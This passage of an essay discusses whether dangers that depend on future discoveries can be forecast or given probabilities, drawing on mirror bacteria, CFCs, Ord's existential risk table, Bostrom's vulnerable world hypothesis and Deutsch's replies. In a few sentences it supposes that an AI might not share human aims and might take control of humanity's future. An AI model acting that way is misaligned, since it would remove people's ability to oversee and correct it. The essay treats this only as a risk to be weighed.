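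That December, 38 scientists, including Church, published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They write that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. They now thought that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous.

Their argument resembles the one about CFCs. An organism that does not interact with the rest of life also has few enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, and most antibiotics would not work on it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use for recognition, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people,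 animals and plants without the special adaptations that ordinary germs need.

Most of the food around such a bacterium would have the wrong handedness, so it would probably grow slowly (Cooper and Sweere, 2026, in *Microbial Primer*). But it might not starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the common bacterium *E. coli* can live on a single suitable source of carbon at 20 micrograms per litre. A slow-growing population can still spread if very little kills it.

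Much remains uncertain. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report behind the warning. Immune systems would not be completely helpless. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that produced antibodies against the anthrax bacterium's outer capsule, which consists of right-handed amino acids. Cooper and Sweere explain why it is hard to say how much such exceptions would help. If the working and impaired parts of the immune system act in parallel, the working parts may compensate. If they act in series, one impaired part could disable the whole system. Two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the system kill at least 40 per cent of patients even with aggressive treatment.

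Biologists can reduce this uncertainty without making a mirror bacterium. Chemical reactions work the same way if every molecule involved is replaced by its mirror image. Biologists can therefore learn how well a mirror bacterium would grow on ordinary food by giving mirror food to an ordinary bacterium, and Cooper and Sweere recommend experiments of this kind. But no laboratory experiment could show how a new branch of life would evolve in every soil and ocean. Some of the answer may be impossible to find without releasing the organism, which would be an irreversible mistake if the warning is right.

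Nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet. In RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate that it could become possible in ten to thirty years. Ireland reported in July that no research group was known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. But chemists have already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up progress. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create such an organism.

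Some scientists still see benefits in creating a mirror organism. At a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a Japanese researcher spoke about new drugs, mirror silk and their likely economic value. WHO replies, in effect, that chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without a living organism.

This case is especially interesting for a follower of Popper because mirror bacteria depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Cooper and Sweere accept that this makes the date hard to predict. But the warning is a conditional prediction, like Szilard's about the chain reaction. If somebody builds an organism with reversed molecules, it will escape most of what keeps bacteria in check. This follows from what biologists already know about such an organism, so the warning does not depend on how they solve the remaining problems.

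### Can anyone call the unknowable dangerous?

Nobody can identify a particular unknowable thing as dangerous, because that would require knowing something about it, though such a thing may still be dangerous. The ozone layer, for example, would have thinned even if Lovelock had never built his detector.

People can, however, make claims about unforeseen things in general. Bostrom's list of ways in which humanity might end includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that we have already imagined all the significant risks. Past surprises support his view. But people have also failed to foresee vaccines, cures and better crops, so being unforeseeable does not by itself make something more likely to be harmful than useful. Whether anyone can give odds is a separate question.

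In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable and that they are soluble. By "soluble" he means that the right knowledge would solve them, though people may not find it in time. He also thinks it irrational to act on what merely might be true. He told Walker that he doesn't step into motorway traffic because it looks as though the next car would hit him, even though it might all be a hologram. By the same reasoning, it was reasonable to choose CFCs over ammonia in 1930, because ammonia was known to be hazardous, while an undiscovered effect of CFCs was only a possibility.

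It would still have been a mistake to conclude that CFCs were safe just because nobody knew how they could do harm. The failure to find a danger is better evidence of safety when people have searched well. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 new chemicals are seriously harmful, and that a good search would find 90 of them. Of the 910 that pass, only 10 are harmful, or about 1 per cent. But if the search covers only fire and poisoning, and the chemicals do harm in some other way, all 1,000 will pass and 10 per cent of them will be harmful. Almost nobody had looked at what CFCs might do in the stratosphere, and nobody had looked thoroughly at the dangers of mirror life before 2024. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere had searched for exactly the process they feared, so their failure to find a danger was much stronger evidence of safety.

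Nor does it follow that people will have time to correct their mistakes. Farman writes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the agreement to phase out CFCs seems to have come "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, explained in his Nobel lecture that luck had played a large part, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead, there might have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. The problem would still have been soluble in Deutsch's sense, but much of the damage would have been done before anyone solved it.

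### Research and preparedness

If something is unknown but not unknowable, people can research it, and they don't always need to know what they are looking for. Rowland and Molina began by asking where a product ends up, which anyone could ask about any product. Similar questions would be useful for other technologies, such as what normally limits the spread of something like this and whether that limit will still apply. The effort of asking is small compared with the harm that could result from missing the answer, though research on mirror life has to stop short of making the organism.

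Research of this kind cannot reveal what is unknowable in advance, so people can only prepare to notice trouble early and to cope with many kinds of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that most of the technologies advanced AI might bring could be ones nobody has imagined. They imagine a century of progress from 1925 happening in ten years, and think the world could have prepared in some ways, although many of the major developments were not close to foreseeable. One of their main proposals is to improve decision-making in general. Deutsch puts more faith in fundamental science, because it can protect people against things they don't yet know about. He gives the example of asteroids from outside the asteroid belt. Nobody can estimate the odds of one hitting the earth, but a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships would be useful whichever direction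 it came from.

People rarely know whether research could fill a gap in their knowledge, so they have reason to do some targeted testing and some general monitoring, which need different equipment. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to detect mirror organisms by the light they give off. Such a test is useful only because somebody has already thought of mirror life. The British station at Halley Bay in Antarctica had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. These measurements revealed the ozone hole, although nobody had set up the instrument to look for the effects of chlorine.

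## Can probabilities be given to dangers that depend on future discoveries?

In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the odds of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the next hundred years at one in six. He built this figure up from a separate estimate for each danger. He explained the odds when the book came out, in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

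| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other known human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
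| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |

Ord calls these figures subjective and says nothing in his book forces the reader to accept them. He included them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book about these dangers and call them only "serious", which might mean one in a million or one in ten. The total allows for the precautions he expects people to take. If people keep mostly ignoring the dangers, he puts the odds at about one in three.

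Ord writes that each of his estimates of existential risk could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA was surprised that Ord thought the margin was so narrow. MichaelA suspects that even after years of research, people may not know the order of magnitude of such a risk.

The last four rows make up nearly all of the total, and they depend heavily on what people will discover or invent. Deutsch rejects such odds unless a good explanation supplies them. He regards a probability as a fact about the world, such as a property of a pack of cards, not a measure of how strongly somebody believes something. He told Walker that the inventors of probability theory used it for games of chance, where they understood the physical process that made the results random. He said they would not have used it to predict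 whether an unexplored part of the world contained another continent. This is why he accepts odds for asteroids from the asteroid belt but not for those from the Oort cloud, a distant region of icy bodies around the solar system.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar exception for asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can estimate how often a very large one occurs. According to Ord, the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the earth is about one in 1.5 million in an average century. The chance is about a hundred times lower for the coming century, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of that size and none will hit the earth.

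But this is the chance of an impact. Ord wanted the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on whether people could deflect the asteroid or find enough to eat afterwards. He learned that none of the proposed methods of deflection would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction, but somebody may invent a better method. So even in Deutsch's own example, the estimate depends on future knowledge as well as physics.

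Ord also puts an upper limit on the probability of natural dangers that nobody has thought of. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent in each century, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The risk from natural causes is therefore probably much lower than 1 per cent per century, unless it has recently increased. This limit also covers objects from the Oort cloud, although nobody has an explanation that gives their probability. One weakness of the argument is that only survivors can make the calculation. It also can't be used for the last four rows, because people have lived with those dangers for a very short time, if at all.

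### Bets and decisions

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed that we can measure how strongly people believe something by what they would stake on it. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if a certain disaster happens by 2100, and nothing otherwise. Alice has to name a price, and a bookmaker then decides whether she buys or sells the ticket at that price. If she names £20, her credence in the disaster is 0.2.

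Her prices also have to be consistent. Suppose she names £90 for a second ticket, which pays £100 if the disaster does not happen. The bookmaker can sell her both tickets for £110, and she will get back only £100 whatever happens. If her two prices came to less than £100, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her instead, and she would again be sure to lose. She can avoid a sure loss only if the prices add up to £100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

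Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but people still have to make decisions about it. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on a defence that would prevent £50 billion of damage. If it cares only about the average result, it should build the defence if the chance of the disaster is above one in fifty and not otherwise. Whatever it decides, it acts as if the chance were above or below that figure. Max Daniel made a similar point in his exchange with Masrani, writing that we have to quantify our uncertainty whether we like it or not.

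The betting argument assumes that Alice must take one side of every bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, questions whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to do this. If Alice may refuse bets, she can offer to buy the first ticket for £6 or less, sell it for £46 or more, and do nothing at prices in between. No bookmaker can then be sure of making money from her, even though she has no single credence. The government doesn't need a single credence either, because it only has to know whether the chance is above or below one in fifty.

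Consistent prices can also be wildly wrong. Alice would be safe from the bookmaker if she priced an alien landing next year at £99 and no landing at £1. Binmore stresses that she can't use a theory based on consistency to judge how accurate her beliefs are.

Still, Deutsch needs at least a rough sense of how likely a danger is. He told Walker that there is a very good argument that we are not doing enough to counteract artificially caused pandemics. Someone who put the chance of such a pandemic at one in a trillion would have no reason to agree. Deutsch would say that he relies on an explanation of how a pandemic could start and what would stop it. But to judge how much effort is enough, he also needs some idea of how likely one is, even if he never states a number.

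### Small and large worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of decisions based on credences in 1954. According to Binmore, Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains this term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives making a can from as little tin as possible as an example of a small-world problem, and designing a flight control system for an aircraft as an example of a large-world problem.

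Savage needed this restriction because of how he thought people should form their credences. In Binmore's account, Alice begins with gut feelings. She imagines every piece of evidence she might receive and asks what she would then believe. Her answers will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. She can do this only if she knows everything that might happen. Binmore thinks this is impossible in science, where we can't guess what possibilities future scientists will consider.

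An obvious reply is to add "something else" to the list of possibilities. Ord does this by giving dangers that nobody has foreseen a probability of one in thirty. He didn't make it lower because people fifty or a hundred years ago would have found it very hard to predict what we now consider the greatest risks. He said he was perhaps less able to defend not making it higher.

The extra entry makes the list complete, but it is hard to revise when new evidence arrives. Suppose physicists announce a new kind of particle. To update his one in thirty by Bayes' rule, Ord would have to estimate how likely the announcement would have been if an unforeseen danger were coming, and how likely if not. He can't do this without some idea of what the danger might be.

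Binmore accepts the use of probabilities by statisticians whose starting assumptions have worked well on similar problems, and he considers Savage's theory as good a tool as any now available. He rejects only the claim that the theory is the one rational way to decide everything. His conclusion is milder than Deutsch's and leaves room for rough or incomplete credences.

### Can a government rely on estimates of AI risk?

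Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI combines two probabilities. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and says that the typical AI researcher agrees. If that happens, he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity will lose control of its future.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events. They object to using such estimates of AI risk to make policy, because a government that restricts what people may do has to give them reasons they could accept, and a number is not such a reason. Giving reasons matters especially if a restriction harms particular groups, as limits on the open release of AI models would harm some companies and researchers.

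Forecasters first look to past cases to justify a probability. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate doesn't depend much on which records they choose. For human extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anybody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the probability, as physics provides for asteroid impacts. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a person will need as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't show whether the AI would be dangerous.

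The remaining basis for such probabilities is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the suggestion that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

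A good track record would be some reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better.

This number is so large partly because most of the imagined forecasts are about events that aren't rare. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent probability. If these estimates are right, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none will. A few hundred forecasts of rare events could therefore show that a forecaster habitually exaggerates. But nobody has 300 cases that resemble extinction by AI, so the conclusion holds for AI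 even though the general claim is too strong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of the risk to be exaggerated. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their estimates. That may be a good principle for a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

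Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that if forecasts of AI risk are so unreliable, it is hard to be sure of this one. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain how restrictions do harm, and people could then criticise that explanation like any other.

Estimates can at least reveal a disagreement. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. Without the number, nobody would have noticed that Khan meant something so different by the word. But a number that is useful in conversation can still be a poor basis for policy. A 1 per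 cent chance that eight billion people will die means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000. If nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth, a government can't use either to decide how much to spend.

### A range instead of a number

Sometimes people can estimate a danger as they now understand it but don't know how a new discovery would change it. Suppose that an engineered virus has a 0.1 probability of causing a disaster if no unforeseen discovery intervenes, and that the chance of such a discovery is 0.4. Let *x* be the probability of the disaster if the discovery is made. The total probability is then

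0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × *x* = 0.06 + 0.4*x*.

The discovery might be a perfect vaccine, which would make *x* equal to 0, or a way for anyone to make the virus at home, which might bring *x* close to 1. So the total could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46.

Binmore proposes ranges of this kind for a person who has just been surprised by an event she had never considered. She can keep her old probabilities for the events she had already considered, but for the new ones she has only a lower and an upper probability. He compares this to an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, but the chance of drawing a white one could be anywhere from zero to two in three.

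If Alice treats all the possibilities as equally likely, the number she gets depends on how she divides them up, even though her knowledge stays the same. If she considers two possibilities after the discovery, disaster and no disaster, *x* is 0.5 and the total is 0.26. If she instead considers three kinds of discovery, one that removes the danger, one that leaves it at 0.1 and one that makes disaster certain, *x* is about 0.37 and the total is about 0.21.

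More research into the virus as people now understand it would not narrow the range, because the width depends on how likely a discovery is and how much it could change the risk. If the first figure turned out to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the range would be 0.12 to 0.52, which is just as wide.

| What people learn | Range |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| The chance of an unforeseen discovery is only 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
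| No discovery could raise the danger above 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| A discovery could only reduce the danger | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Short-term forecasts usually have a narrower range because there is less time for a surprise. People can also limit *x* without knowing what the discovery will be. For example, a large stock of good masks would give some protection against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has imagined.

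A follower of Deutsch will ask what justifies the 0.4, which is the estimated probability of a discovery whose content is unknown. If that probability could also be anything from 0 to 1, so could the total, and the calculation would be useless. A forecaster could estimate it by counting how often surprises have changed similar dangers in the past, but the range would then be only as reliable as the reasons for treating those dangers as similar and for expecting surprises to continue at the same rate.

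If the reasons are good enough, the range can be enough to make some decisions. Suppose the disaster would cause 100 units of damage and three precautions would each prevent it completely.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth paying if the probability is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | Pay for it |
| 20 | 0.20 | Depends on *x* |
| 60 | 0.60 | Don't pay for it |

The cheapest precaution is worthwhile even if it would fail completely after the discovery, because it would still prevent the disaster if no discovery were made. The probability that no discovery is made and the disaster occurs is 0.06, so the precaution would save 6 units on average and cost 2. A ban on research would need a separate calculation because it would change the probability of the discovery.

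For the middle case, Binmore suggests using an average of the lower and upper probabilities. The ordinary average of 0.06 and 0.46 is 0.26, which is high enough to justify the precaution. He also considers the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is about 0.17 and too low to justify it. Both averages use the same information about the virus, so Alice's choice between them depends on how she wants to deal with uncertainty. She might do better to look for a cheaper precaution or one that she can stop later.

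Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add the stricter requirement that the policies do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The precaution that costs 2 units would fail this test if preventing the disaster were its only benefit. The masks might pass because they would also be useful in an ordinary flu season. The reader who commented on their essay also wanted to check that a policy still helps if the risk is high.

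The method stops being useful if the loss has no limit. If we count everyone who might ever live, preventing extinction is worth so much that almost any precaution seems justified, whatever the range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Koehler raised with Ord the related worry that we would end up most concerned about whatever we know least about. Ord agreed, and said he would be much less worried about AI without the specific arguments that it might take control from us. A range needs such an argument to support its lower end, since people can imagine any number of disasters whose probability range starts at zero.

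### Are forecasts of danger too pessimistic?

Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* that trying to know the unknowable creates a bias towards pessimism. Forecasters have only present knowledge, and people can often imagine a problem long before its solution. In his example, a forecaster in 1900 could have stated the problem of supplying electricity but would not have thought of uranium. Michelson made a similar mistake about physics. The expansion of the universe had never occurred to him, so he never judged how likely it was.

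This seems right for many dangers that people have already identified, such as famine. But if forecasters know that their estimates are too high, they can lower them until they no longer know whether they are too high or too low, even without knowing what the solution will be. Ord did something like this when he lowered his estimate from one in three to one in six because he expected people to respond to the dangers.

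Even the direction of the correction is very informative, although Deutsch can rightly reply that nobody knows its size. In the virus example, if we knew that an unforeseen discovery would on average reduce the danger, *x* would be below 0.1, and the total would be between 0.06 and 0.10 instead of between 0.06 and 0.46. Someone who thinks we can know nothing about the effects of future discoveries is not entitled to assume even the direction.

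Forecasters also leave out dangers that nobody has imagined. In 1930, a list of the dangers of refrigerants would have included fire and poisoning but not damage to the ozone layer. A forecaster may therefore overestimate each danger on the list and still underestimate the total. Forecasters cannot tell which error is larger, because they would have to compare dangers and solutions that nobody has foreseen.

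An estimate for a danger that looks unlikely has more room to rise than to fall. Without the discovery, the probability of disaster from the virus was 0.1. The discovery could reduce the total by at most 0.04 but could increase it by as much as 0.36. This is one way to understand Ord's remark that uncertainty "generally counts against you". The opposite is true if disaster looks nearly certain. With 0.9 in place of 0.1, the range would be 0.54 to 0.94, so the estimate could fall further than it could rise. Ord accepts this too, and says that nobody can put the risk from AI at 90 per cent without knowing what the AI will look like.

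Past forecasts don't show a consistent bias towards pessimism either. The famines predicted in *The Population Bomb* fit Deutsch's claim, but he told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. He thinks that a rigid pessimism set in during the twentieth century. Forecasters in both centuries had only the knowledge of their own time, so that limitation can't by itself explain why one group was hopeful and the other gloomy. The forecasters of 2022 expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Failed predictions of human extinction can't show a bias towards pessimism, because nobody would be around to record a successful one.

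There is a better reason, unrelated to future knowledge, to suspect that the largest figures in a list like Ord's are too high. Suppose that ten dangers each have a true probability of one in 1,000, and that a forecaster is equally likely to make each estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate will be one in 100, and so top the list, is 99.9 per cent. The same thing can happen when the true risks differ, especially if the estimates are very uncertain. Forecasters can correct for this by moving their most uncertain estimates closer to the rest. But how far they should move them depends on how much the true risks differ, and nobody knows that for the last four rows of Ord's table.

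## Does faster discovery make a civilisation safer or more exposed?

Nobody can predict what most discoveries will be, but people influence how quickly they come by funding or restricting research. Nick Bostrom thinks continued discovery may well produce a technology that ruins civilisation. David Deutsch thinks a civilisation is in greater danger if it slows discovery down.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and some grey ones, which did moderate harm or had mixed results. A black ball is an invention that would, invariably or by default, destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care. People also can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent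 something.

Szilard's chain reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and to persuade them not to publish, he would have had to tell them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students it sent home would have wondered why. Some would have worked it out, and before long anybody with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

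According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

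He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have an incentive to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to hit back |
| 2b | A great many people gain by each doing a little damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
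| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

Physicists think the last example has a negligible chance of happening, but their analysis could contain a mistake. Bostrom considers it lucky that nuclear weapons designers miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test and not the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

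Bostrom thinks states would need extremely effective policing to guard against the first type. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. He imagines a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would look for suspicious activity and alert human officers, who could send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Policing does little to stop a state that wants to strike first, so guarding against the second type would require a global authority that can make states cooperate.

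Bostrom thinks it may be too late to build either of these once a black ball appears, because there may be only hours or days of warning. He also accepts that a surveillance system built for emergencies could help a tyrant, and he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

### Deutsch's reply

When Walker put this argument to him, Deutsch rejected both the reasoning and the conclusion. He thinks the urn is misleading because it doesn't show that every white ball people take out reduces the number of black ones. Fundamental knowledge does this best, because it also works against unforeseen threats. The germ theory of disease, for example, has helped doctors deal with infections that nobody had seen when scientists proposed it.

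Deutsch also appeals to history. He counts six or eight species, including our own, that could create explanations, since he thinks even making a campfire takes explanatory knowledge. All the others are extinct, and ours nearly died out at least once. Every civilisation before the present one has perished, the longest-lived after about 4,000 years. He thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, and that no civilisation has perished from too much scientific knowledge.

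Deutsch argues that the few people who might want to destroy civilisation are outnumbered by those who could work on countermeasures. He thinks well-meaning people have a natural advantage but will lose it if they restrict their own research, because their enemies won't do the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids, since somebody could use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Deutsch wants people to develop this technology faster. He calls Bostrom's proposals a recipe for totalitarianism and, even worse, for the destruction of civilisation, because he thinks only the rapid growth of knowledge can save it from whatever comes next.

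Part of this reply doesn't apply to Bostrom, because he also opposes a general halt to research. He thinks a halt would be almost impossible, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that strong policing and global governance would make it safe to keep inventing. But Deutsch's complaint still applies to the surveillance. Bostrom concedes that people who know they are on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Such people would probably produce fewer new ideas, including ideas for countermeasures.

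The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppressive government may create people who want to destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence that this happens often, and the effect might not matter much even if it does. Suppose that a new weapon would ruin civilisation if enough people were willing to use it, and that the number needed is somewhere between one and 10,000. If each tenfold step in this range is equally likely, doubling the number of willing people would change the outcome in only about 7.5 per cent of cases, because a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step and the range has four steps. By similar reasoning, Bostrom estimates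 that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

### A small model

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement about the urn. Suppose first that every draw has a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, however many white balls people have already drawn. The chance of surviving 300 draws is then 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

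Now suppose, as Deutsch would expect, that each draw also cuts the remaining danger by 1 per cent. The first draw has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the second 0.99 per cent, the third 0.9801 per cent, and so on. The chance of surviving 300 draws is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0099) × (1 − 0.009801) × … ≈ 0.39.

The two models differ even more in the long run. Civilisation is certain to perish eventually if the danger of each draw stays constant, but it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever if the danger falls, because later draws become so safe that they add little to the total risk. If each draw instead made the next one 1 per cent more dangerous, the chance of surviving 300 draws would be about two in a billion.

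Deutsch's version of the urn does not by itself support faster discovery, because every draw is still a risk. A civilisation that draws once a year has a 53 per cent chance of surviving a century (100 draws), while one that draws three times a year has a 39 per cent chance (300 draws). The faster pace is justified only if new knowledge also reduces dangers that people face whether or not they invent anything new, such as plagues, asteroids and existing weapons.

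The next table adds such dangers to the falling model. Each discovery still begins with a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, but it now also reduces the other dangers by 1 per cent. The figures are the chances of surviving a century.

| Other dangers at the start | One discovery a year | Three discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 50% | 37% |
| 1% a year | 28% | 28% |
| 2% a year | 15% | 20% |

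Faster discovery makes a civilisation safer only if the other dangers it faces are large enough compared with the danger of making a discovery. Natural dangers alone are probably too small, at least for human extinction, since our species has survived them for about 200,000 years. Deutsch's argument therefore requires either that existing technologies pose large dangers or that new ones pose very little. One of these may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that knowledge solves problems.

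### What can survivors learn from history?

Bostrom says humanity has been lucky, and Deutsch says too much science has never destroyed a civilisation. Both statements fit the same history. Suppose a hundred civilisations each make 300 draws. About five will survive if the danger is constant and about 39 if it falls, but every surviving civilisation will have a record of 300 safe draws. An outside observer who could count the failures could tell the two models apart. The survivors can learn much less from their own record, because they know of only one civilisation and could not have recorded its destruction.

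Local collapses are better evidence, because neighbours or later visitors could see what had happened. But they don't all support Deutsch. Bostrom mentions Jared Diamond's account of Easter Island and of Mesa Verde in North America, where people are supposed to have cut down their forests and then suffered an environmental collapse. Diamond's account of Easter Island is disputed. European ships and weapons brought disaster to many peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom also thinks that our species' superior technology probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, and they are presumably one of the species Deutsch has in mind.

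Deutsch could answer that these victims didn't know how to defend themselves. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. But a civilisation that discovered Bostrom's easy bomb and destroyed itself a week later also wouldn't have known how to stop people from using the bomb. We can attribute any disaster to a lack of knowledge in this sense without learning whether faster research would have prevented it or brought it on sooner.

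Ancient collapses also left people elsewhere who carried on and sometimes recovered the lost knowledge. An engineered pandemic could spread everywhere within months. Technologies that might destroy civilisation worldwide have existed for less than a century, which is too short a time to show that humanity can survive their existence.

### Useful knowledge is also dangerous

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that fundamental knowledge is mainly protective. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that any deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning that people can use it for both good and harm. Scientists used quantum mechanics to develop semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had these benefits without the danger.

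Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, explains how useful research in biology can also produce dangerous knowledge. Some gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. To make these therapies work well, researchers have to learn to control the virus's spread, its side effects and its ability to avoid the immune system. Somebody who knows how to make a virus less harmful can often use the same knowledge to make it more harmful. People sometimes also discover a danger by accident, as when researchers made a form of mousepox that killed vaccinated mice.

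Fundamental knowledge protects people against unforeseen threats because it applies to so many things, but it can also create unforeseen threats for the same reason, which is a serious problem for Deutsch's reply. Nielsen calls the balance of harm and benefit an empirical question about our universe, and so far he finds the good and bad uses thoroughly mixed together.

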